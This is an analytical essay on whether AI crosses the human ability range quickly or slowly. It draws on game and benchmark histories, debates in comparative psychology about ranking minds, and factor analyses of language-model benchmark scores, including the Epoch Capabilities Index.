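Chess has the best measurements. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures the crossing from a program rated about 800, a beginner's score, to Rybka 1.2, whose rating of 2,902 was higher than any person's. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years before Rybka, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The crossing took 49 years, during which the best programs gained about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the top rating was 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. Nothing special seems to have happened at either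 edge of the human range. The starting rating is the least reliable figure, because it comes from Hans Moravec and AI Impacts could find no source for it.

The dates for draughts are shakier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts beginner level at about 1956, partly because a demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program that year reportedly raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. It dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the world champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games against the program Chinook and then withdrew because he had cancer.

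Both sides have used Go as evidence. Alexander noted in the FAQ that the best program of 1997 needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old, and that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measured from beginner level and found that AI took more than thirty years to cross the human range. The two accounts are compatible because AI took decades to cross the range if it starts at a beginner, but only about six months if it starts at the weakest professional. Grace also notes that the top ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones, which would make progress through the top levels look fast.

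Image recognition fits the narrow-band view best. AI needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to overtake a trained one. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its human range on only a few people. The bottom is the median score of five people, the researchers and a few friends, which was 81% of pictures identified correctly with five guesses at each. The top is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised. People don't practise labelling ImageNet pictures from childhood, as some do chess, so a very gifted and dedicated person might have stayed ahead of AI for longer.

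Most of the cases where AI took a long time to cross the human range come from board games, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges. Board games also can't test the part of the argument about animals. The first complete chess program already played like a human beginner, so there was no long period of progress below the human range to compare with the progress through it.

How fast AI crosses the human range also depends on whether the crossing is measured in one program's training time or in years of progress across the field. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, passed the best humans after hours of practice. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* does not count this as a fast crossing, because earlier programs had reached the level of a weak human player decades before. But it concedes that training time may be the better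 guide to how quickly a powerful new system would cross the range.

### Why similar brains can perform so differently

Alexander found Grace's cases very convincing, and in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay he withdrew his support for the argument. But he was then puzzled about why, if human brains are so alike, machines needed decades to get from the level of a poor player to that of a great one.

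Grace explains the variation in human ability by the different harmful mutations people carry. New ones appear in every generation, so ability will vary however hard it is to improve on the basic design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to build. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a healthy person's, yet an AI at the level of a brain-dead person could be a very long way from the level of a healthy one. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from anatomy but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. AI Impacts says we can learn very little from human variation about how fast AI will improve.

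Alexander accepted that mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the differences should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. He also considered whether chess is unnatural for human brains, which may play it about as inefficiently as a computer does sums on a calculator built from blocks inside a video game instead of directly. That explanation doesn't fit driving well, because driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do. Yet as far as he could tell in 2017, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

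He came to take seriously the idea that the human range is huge. On what he called a "Zoological IQ", mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project takes five years to get from nothing to the chimpanzee, it gains four points a year and, at that rate, needs another 45 years to reach Einstein. More than 37 of those years fall between the village idiot and Einstein. He compared people to whales, noting that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do.

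His evidence for this was thin, and he presented it as thin. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The largest human brain was therefore 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was 550 bigger than the largest chimpanzee brain. He treated these differences as about equal after making some allowance for chimpanzees' smaller bodies.

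Measurements of performance support both a wide and a narrow human range. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people and often found only a two- or threefold difference in basic capacities. Both findings can be true if small advantages multiply. Someone who is 30% better than a colleague at each of eight stages of a project would produce about eight times as much. People could then differ little in underlying ability but widely in results, which is close to Salamon's point.

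### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics provides a more recent test of this view than board games. In 2021, the best models scored far below a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics on the MATH benchmark, but a year later they scored higher than that student. By the summer of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

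The next step was even faster. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection of very difficult mathematics problems, includes research-level questions. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

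The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on 43 problems in a corrected version that Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean only about 9% on the sound problems.

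AI therefore went from well below a reluctant PhD student to nearly perfect scores on research-level problems in about five years. That is a tenth of the time it took in chess, though much longer than Bostrom's few moments. FrontierMath covers only part of mathematics, because its problems have definite answers to check against, while a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

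AI moved through the human range faster in mathematics than in chess partly because people added computation faster. Chess machines took about four decades to gain their seven orders of magnitude in search, while effective compute for language models, at its long-run rate, would have grown by five orders of magnitude in five years. The comparison is rough, because the chess figure counts moves searched during a game and the language model figure mostly measures computation in training. But it suggests that the human range in mathematics may not be much narrower than in chess, and that developers covered the distance faster.

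### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the gap, at least partly out of "youthful idealism".

He did defend part of his record. He said his peers had made one clear bet against him on the subject and he had won it, probably referring to a bet about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. He also said the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, about as long as the crossing takes on Alexander's revised scale.

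Five years is a small share of the field's history, but it is much longer than the timescale Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that year, he predicted a sudden local jump in ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the jump at some point in AI's development, so slow progress up to now doesn't rule it out.

Yudkowsky added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%. If models began crossing the human range in 2024, they had been doing so for about a year when he wrote, and nobody could say how long the crossing would take.

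Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the 2008 essay to be about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's, and they couldn't see why slow progress through the human range would count against it. The text supports their reading, since the diagram has no time axis and much of the essay is about minds far beyond Einstein's. Others remembered the argument as a forecast of how fast AI would advance. One who had worked at Yudkowsky's research institute recalled taking it to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

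Yudkowsky conceded only that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not retract his claim about the room above the human level, and chess supports that claim. The best program of 2020 was rated 676 points above the highest rating a person had ever held. By the standard formula, a person that far behind would score about 2% of the points.

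### Did human text slow the crossing?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think the delay comes from how developers train language models. Ordinary people wrote most of the text on the web, so a model that learns to imitate it reaches a roughly ordinary level within a single training run. To go further, it needs examples of exceptional thinking, which are scarce, or a lot of practice with rewards, which takes more computation for each gain. If they are right, the delay is specific to imitation, and a system that learned another way might still move through the human range without slowing down.

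The slowdown is hard to find in the data, which weakens this explanation. Performance has kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of computation, and time horizons have, if anything, grown faster since developers stopped relying mainly on bigger training runs. The two sides may again disagree partly because they are measuring progress over different timescales. A single training run takes a model from random output to something like human level in months, which makes the years between later generations look slow, even though progress from one generation to the next has been fairly smooth.

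Another explanation is that AI models have used knowledge to make up for limited intelligence. Having read far more than any person, a model can often solve a problem because it knows how people solved similar ones. If adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, models that mostly gain knowledge will take years to cross even a narrow range. People still learn more than AI does from the same amount of experience. For example, a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

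That comparison may be unfair to the programs. Practice games are very easy to generate, so researchers have had little reason to make the programs learn from fewer, and their networks are tiny compared with a brain. Intelligence and knowledge may also be hard to separate. In experiments, human infants outperform chimpanzees more at copying other people than at solving problems on their own.

### What would decide it

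The explanation about knowledge is the easiest to test. Researchers could invent a game, give people and successive AI models the same thousand practice rounds, and compare how much each improved. If newer models kept getting better at mathematics and programming but hardly any better at learning the new game, knowledge would explain much of their progress. Testing the explanation about human text would require a system with broad abilities that had learned mostly from its own experience. If that explanation is right, the system should pass through the human range without slowing down. AlphaZero did this, but only in board games.

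Neither test would show how wide the human range is, because people still disagree about whether AI has entered it. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* puts AI below the village idiot overall when the ability to act independently is included, and warns that AI could still leap past Einstein before anyone noticed. Someone who goes by exam results would say AI entered the range years ago. There is plenty of evidence for both views because models' abilities are so uneven.

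Whole jobs would be a better measure than either. For a given profession, researchers could record when AI first does the entire job unaided as well as someone near the bottom, and when it first does so as well as the best. If the second date followed the first by a few months in most professions, Yudkowsky's original picture would be about right, and the past few years would look like a slow approach to the human range. If the gap were ten years, the human range would be wide in the sense that matters to employers and governments, however similar human brains are.

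## The view that there is no single ladder

Some writers deny that all minds can be placed on a single scale. The steady-climb and narrow-band views both rely on such a scale, though they differ on how minds are spaced along it. Psychologists who study animals were arguing about this long before it came up for language models.

### Why a dog is not an improved rat

Aristotle arranged nature on a scale of perfection that rose from rocks through plants and animals to people. Later writers called it the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. After Darwin, psychologists called it the phylogenetic scale, which made the ladder sound like a finding about evolution. In 1958 the psychologist Harry Harlow wrote that animals' ability to solve learning problems would roughly match their positions on that scale.

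*The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes the experiments that provoked the best-known attack on this idea. In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman and his colleagues compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one task, an animal learned which of two choices brought a reward, and then the experimenters repeatedly switched the reward from one choice to the other. Rats got better at coping with the switch. Bitterman concluded at the time that goldfish never did, though he later withdrew that conclusion. He sorted the animals' performances into "ratlike" and "fishlike" and wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

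William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell replied in 1969 that there is no single scale. Evolution produced a branching tree with every living species at the tip of a branch, so a rat is no higher than a goldfish. Bitterman's five animals don't descend from one another, so the differences between them can't show the stages through which intelligence evolved.

The same goes for placing dogs one step above rats. The last common ancestor of rats and dogs was neither a rat nor a dog, and both lines have been evolving since. Dewey, in an introductory psychology textbook, points out that putting rat, cat, monkey and human in a row implies that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat. There is no reason to expect that, or to expect that an AI system with a rat's abilities would need only a bit more of the same to match a dog.

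Living species did not descend from one another, which is a strong objection to treating them as stages but a weaker one to ranking them. Runners can be ranked by their times even though none is another's ancestor. Macphail accepted the point about descent, but he thought we could reasonably call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. He also said that for the rungs to be real stages, every lineage would have to gain the same mental abilities in the same order, with each new ability depending on the earlier ones. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defends a modified ladder of this general kind, with levels of increasing complexity.

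Bitterman's own results are hard to reconcile with any such ladder. His turtles behaved like rats on spatial problems and like fish on visual ones, so they belong on two rungs. Pigeons showed the same split on one of his two tasks.

Psychologists still disagree about whether species can be ranked by intelligence. Macphail concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, which would put goldfish and chimpanzees at the same level. Most of his colleagues disliked this conclusion, and two of them called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", as Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*. Ranking has even become popular again. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises what it calls the field's dominant approach, which treats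 general intelligence as something that species have more or less of. *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018), a review of research on dogs, considers their way of life and their relatives instead of placing them in any such order. So biologists have ruled out the idea that living animals mark a path from simple minds to ours, but they haven't shown that ranking animals by ability is impossible.

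### When profiles cross

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, applied the argument to AI. He named eight very different animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and wrote that we have no scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability, but some of its other abilities are weak compared with ours. Kelly expected AI systems to have a similar mix of strong and weak abilities, and concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

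"Meaningless" goes too far. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it is more capable however we weigh the tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-2 come close to being such a pair. The trouble starts when the two profiles cross. Take an imaginary AI system that solves 90% of mathematics problems and 30% of unfamiliar games, and a child who solves 10% of the problems and 70% of the games. If a share p of the test is mathematics, their average scores are

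system: 90p + 30(1 − p)

child: 10p + 70(1 − p)

The system and the child score the same when mathematics makes up one third of the test. The system scores higher if the share is larger and lower if it is smaller, so their ranking depends on the mix of questions the test writer chooses.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a general version of this. He defines the generality of an agent A as

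G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)].

Generality here is the agent's average performance Π on tasks τ drawn at random from some distribution μ and attempted within a budget B of computation, time and other resources. In the example above, μ is the share of mathematics. Majumdar argues that generality cannot be given a value until somebody specifies μ, and that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people vary and nobody has agreed on the tasks or on how to combine them.

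He also argues that a system can lose its claim to general intelligence because of a tiny change in the tasks. That depends on the kind of change. Replacing 1% of the tasks can't move an average score by more than one percentage point, but changing every task slightly can lower it much more, as has happened with language models on school arithmetic.

Kelly also argued that a mind built to do everything would lose to specialists, just as a Swiss army knife does no job very well. This argument has aged less well, since one language model can now write software, translate and solve research-level mathematics better than most of the specialised programs of 2017 did. But his forecast that no single system would do everything better than humans do has held up so far.

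### Strange intelligence, premise by premise

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the case against the line. It has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a being can do well with some and badly with others.
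3. Nobody can list and weigh them all without making arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different number.
4. Ability at one kind of task is often a poor guide to ability at another, especially across species, so a single number throws away a great deal of information.

They conclude that no single scale can rank all minds without arbitrary choices.

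The second premise is hard to dispute. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare someone who faults a chess program for failing at human tasks to a dolphin who faults humans for failing at dolphin tasks.

The third premise is less decisive than it looks, because arbitrary weights matter only when different reasonable weights give different answers. An inflation index also depends on somebody's choice of goods, but if nearly all prices double, every sensible basket will show it. Whether the choice of weights matters for AI depends on the fourth premise. If systems that are good at one thing are usually good at most others, the choice will hardly change the ranking. Statisticians can test for this pattern using factor analysis of many models'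 scores. The philosophical argument therefore rests on an empirical claim, and AI models could differ from animals in this respect.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned against expecting AI to become just like us before it surpasses us. Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a system could pass the human level with a mix of strengths very unlike a human's, as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". "Strange" here means unlike us, and leaves open whether AI is above or below us.

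The best evidence for this view comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees the change, yet a program that usually labels pictures correctly will mislabel it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

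It follows that neither one silly mistake nor one brilliant result shows how capable a system is in general. This is an objection both to critics who collect blunders and to executives who announce PhD-level models. A blunder that would be damning in a student may be almost no guide to how a model will do on other tasks.

### What a jagged profile does to a rung

If we know that someone is a high school student, we can guess that she can do many things nobody has tested her on, such as counting the letters in a word, following the plot of a film and learning a card game. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that such guesses fail for AI. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but AI systems have jagged abilities, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, sometimes when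 the tasks look almost the same.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when this kind of irrelevant detail was added to problems. Mitchell doesn't give children's scores on the altered problems, and some children would surely be misled too. Still, someone who had seen only the models' scores on the original problems would not have predicted the drop.

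In another example of a misleading high score, researchers in 2018 described a program that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. A dermatologist with the same score could probably also assess lesions without a ruler beside them.

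The table shows what happens when we try to place GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, on a single ladder. The FrontierMath figure comes from QbitAI, the figure for the original ARC puzzles is OpenAI's own, from *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and the ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Task | Astra's score, September 2026 | Comparison with people | Nearest rung |
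|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | Includes research-level problems | Above an expert |
| ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles | 98.5% | People averaged 84% | Level with a sharp student |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 62.7% on the standard software | Human baseline of 100% | Below an ordinary person |

The rungs in the last column are rough judgments. The top row is rated above an expert because few mathematicians could do well on research problems outside their own field. The bottom row is less certain, because Astra may lose marks for clumsy play as well as for failing, and because the baseline is not a children's score. Physical tasks give clearer examples of a small child beating AI. A four-year-old can peel a banana, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed manual dexterity in February 2026 among the things AI still struggles with.

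Judging Astra by a single label would lead to bad decisions about what to use it for, such as expecting it to find the games easy because it was called above an expert, or never giving it a theorem to prove because of how it did in the games.

Mitchell also describes a more radical view, held by some scholars, that language models are less like individual minds than like libraries, markets or the printing press, which help people use knowledge that others have built up. If so, it makes little more sense to ask whether a model has reached high-school level than to ask whether a library has. The comparison is less apt for newer systems that carry out long tasks on their own than for chatbots that answer questions.

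### A flood instead of a climb

Moravec also ranked robots with guppies, but in a 1997 passage quoted in *AI: The Great Flood*, he described a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Improving computers are like water rising over this land. We live on the peaks because our ancestors' survival depended on those skills, and reaching the rest takes us great effort.

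This view explains why AI often masters skills in what seems the wrong order. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's 1988 remark that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at drawing boxes around the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

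We can estimate how uneven the land is from figures in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and asked how much a machine would need to match a person:

| Task | Computing power needed to match a person |
|---|---|
| General-purpose calculation | under 0.000001 MIPS |
| World-championship chess | about 3,000,000 MIPS |
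| Everything a human brain does | about 100,000,000 MIPS |

Calculation and chess are more than 12 orders of magnitude apart in the computing power they require, while chess and the whole brain are only about 1.5 apart. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the rate he gave for the 1980s, computers would take over 60 years to get from calculation to chess and less than eight more to cover everything else. Steady growth in computing power would therefore look like decades of progress on narrow tasks, followed by a sudden rush.

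These heights are poorly supported. Moravec got the brain's figure by estimating that the retina does the work of 1,000 MIPS and multiplying by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger. He then assumed that Garry Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, but it makes the estimate fit Deep Blue's power. He also left out how hard the software might be to write.

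The flood resembles the ladder in that its water has the same level everywhere. AI still has a single quantity that rises over time, and the ladder is wrong only about where it places the human levels. That may be why Moravec saw no conflict between the two pictures. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he compared building intelligent machines to slowly flooding puddles, then predicted robots with the brainpower of a guppy, a lizard, a mammal, a primate and finally a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject the common water level as well as the placement of the human levels.

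Moravec also misjudged parts of the terrain. He put social interaction among the peaks, and in 2000 he doubted that reasoning programs would acquire broad verbal common sense in the coming decades. Robots still fumble with objects, but chatbots now hold long, sensible conversations. They learned to do this from huge amounts of text, a method he hadn't considered in that essay. If people can revise the heights after each advance in AI, the map will fit any history, so it is useful for forecasting only if somebody fixes the heights in advance.

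### Do the gaps close?

People who defend the line can accept this unevenness and point out that AI keeps improving at the tasks it was bad at. In the discussion under Expertium's post, a reader gave the 269-word task to o3, a newer OpenAI model, and it got the length exactly right. Expertium had written that Gemini couldn't beat Pokémon, then added a correction because Gemini had finished the game, though only after hundreds of hours. Another reader asked how long it would be before AI was vastly beyond human experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another.

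At that point the profiles would no longer cross. AI would rank above people however we weighted the tasks, and the line would show that ranking correctly even if AI's abilities were as uneven as ever. The line can therefore describe the distant past and a possible future quite well but be nearly useless for the years in between.

The ARC benchmarks are a good test of this reply because their designers choose tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard. These are the scores of the leading models of each date, not of one model as it improved:

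| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 43% (July 2024) | 98.5% (September 2026, OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026, OpenAI's figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026, standard software) |

These results support the reply. Models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-2 to nearly mastering it in sixteen months, and they covered more than half of ARC-AGI-3 in six. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, so the rise didn't come from a single model. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from how it keeps track of a long game. Engineers can improve that without training a new model.

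But test designers found other gaps as the old ones closed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while a preview version of it scored 0.37% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* and *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). A person who found the puzzles that easy would not usually be helpless at the games. Earlier models would presumably have been just as bad at the games, so the gap probably existed before the designers tested for it.

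The ARC record is mixed evidence. Each new gap between humans and models has closed faster than the last, which supports the idea of a steady rise, but the designers could still find an enormous gap in 2026, as the critics would expect. ARC is also famous, so developers have a strong incentive to work on tasks like these. Models may be improving much more slowly on tasks that are easy for humans but have no published scores.

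Better evidence would come from tasks that nobody chose for their difficulty. Researchers could record what ordinary ten-year-olds do in a week, draw a few hundred of those tasks at random, and keep them secret. Each year they would give the leading models both the old tasks and a fresh random sample. If the models failed fewer of the fresh tasks every year, the gaps would really be closing, and one line would fairly summarize how AI compared with people. If they mastered the old tasks but kept failing the same share of fresh ones, developers would only be patching the gaps they knew about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from us, so they should predict that the failure rate will level off above zero.

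## Whether one number can sum up AI ability

Among language models, performance on one commonly used benchmark is a very good guide to performance on others. A model that beats its rivals at school mathematics will probably beat them at programming and biology questions too. This matters because the philosophical case against a single scale relies on the testable claim that ability at one kind of task is often a poor guide to ability at another. Psychologists found a similar correlation between abilities in people more than a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods for studying it.

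### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others that looked unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity influenced all the scores and called it *g*. Statisticians call this a general factor, a dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* corresponds to anything in the brain. Test scores might instead correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them.

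To look for a general factor in AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales the columns to have the same average and spread. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and studies usually report the share of the total variation it captures.

That share depends on how closely the tests agree. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then

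share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If five tests are unrelated, the first component captures 20% of the variation in scores, because it is one of five components. A correlation of 0.71 between the tests raises that share to 77%, and perfect correlation raises it to 100%. In people the share is typically 40% to 60%, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Some studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that focuses on the variation tests share and can include several factors at once. Percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

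### One factor or several

The first study of this kind, Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), used scores from only 29 models. It found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of text. The factors overlapped. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. It also reports a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of a model's size, so bigger models were generally better at comprehension.

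In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample of 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. That factor alone did not fit the scores well enough, so they added a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They thought "achievement" described the general factor better than "intelligence", because it looked like accumulated knowledge and they saw little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

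In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built another combined measure of ability, which relied on a link between performance and training computation. More recent work has mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since tests that rank models similarly mostly measure the same thing.

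| Study | Models | Tests | Factors found | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, 2023 | 29 | A broad set of language tests | Three, overlapping | 33% for the largest (of the variation the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 65.6% for the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | One | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

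The two figures in the last row differ because newer models do better on all five of Krakauer's tests, with scores rising from poor in 2023 to good in late 2024. That rise would produce a strong general factor even if scores on different tests were unrelated among models released in the same month. Krakauer therefore measured how far each model's scores were above or below the trend for its release date, and repeated the analysis on those differences. The share fell to 77%, which is still high, so a model that beats others of the same date on one test tends to beat them on the rest.

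The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the first component's declining share of the variation among recent models. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer thinks AI abilities are spreading out in new directions instead of converging on one general ability. But the 64% comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Scores for four models can't have more than three components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

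He also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of tests then had a negative correlation, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but most of the effect probably comes from the subtraction itself. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average, which leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. Five numbers that add up to zero and have similar spreads have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern among the tests may still mean something, since competition mathematics stayed close to PhD-level science, and school arithmetic stayed close to short programming tasks.

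### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Krakauer could use only 19 of his 39 models because the others lacked a score on at least one of the five tests. This problem gets worse over longer periods. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on FrontierMath, and recent models would all get nearly full marks on the tests that people used for GPT-2.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that have never taken the same test. Their method gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

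score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above the difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes, and it is steeper when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

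Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium test, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one. All three tests have a slope of 1, and we set the easy test's difficulty at 0.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 12% | not taken |
| New model | not taken | 88% | 50% |

A score of 88% means that a model's ability is 2 units above the test's difficulty. The old model scored 88% on the easy test, which has a difficulty of 0, so its ability is 2. Its 12% on the medium test means that its ability is 2 units below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 4. The new model scored 88% on the medium test, so its ability is 6, and its 50% on the hard test means that the hard test's difficulty is also 6. The old model should then score about 2% on the hard test, which it has never taken. No model took both the easy and hard tests,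 but they can be placed on the same scale because both models took the medium test.

Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. They adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI uses the method with newer data for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

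They admit that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. Some errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

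### The trend since GPT-4

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the edition Epoch AI used to study the trend, and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of about 41 points in three and a half years, or 12 a year.

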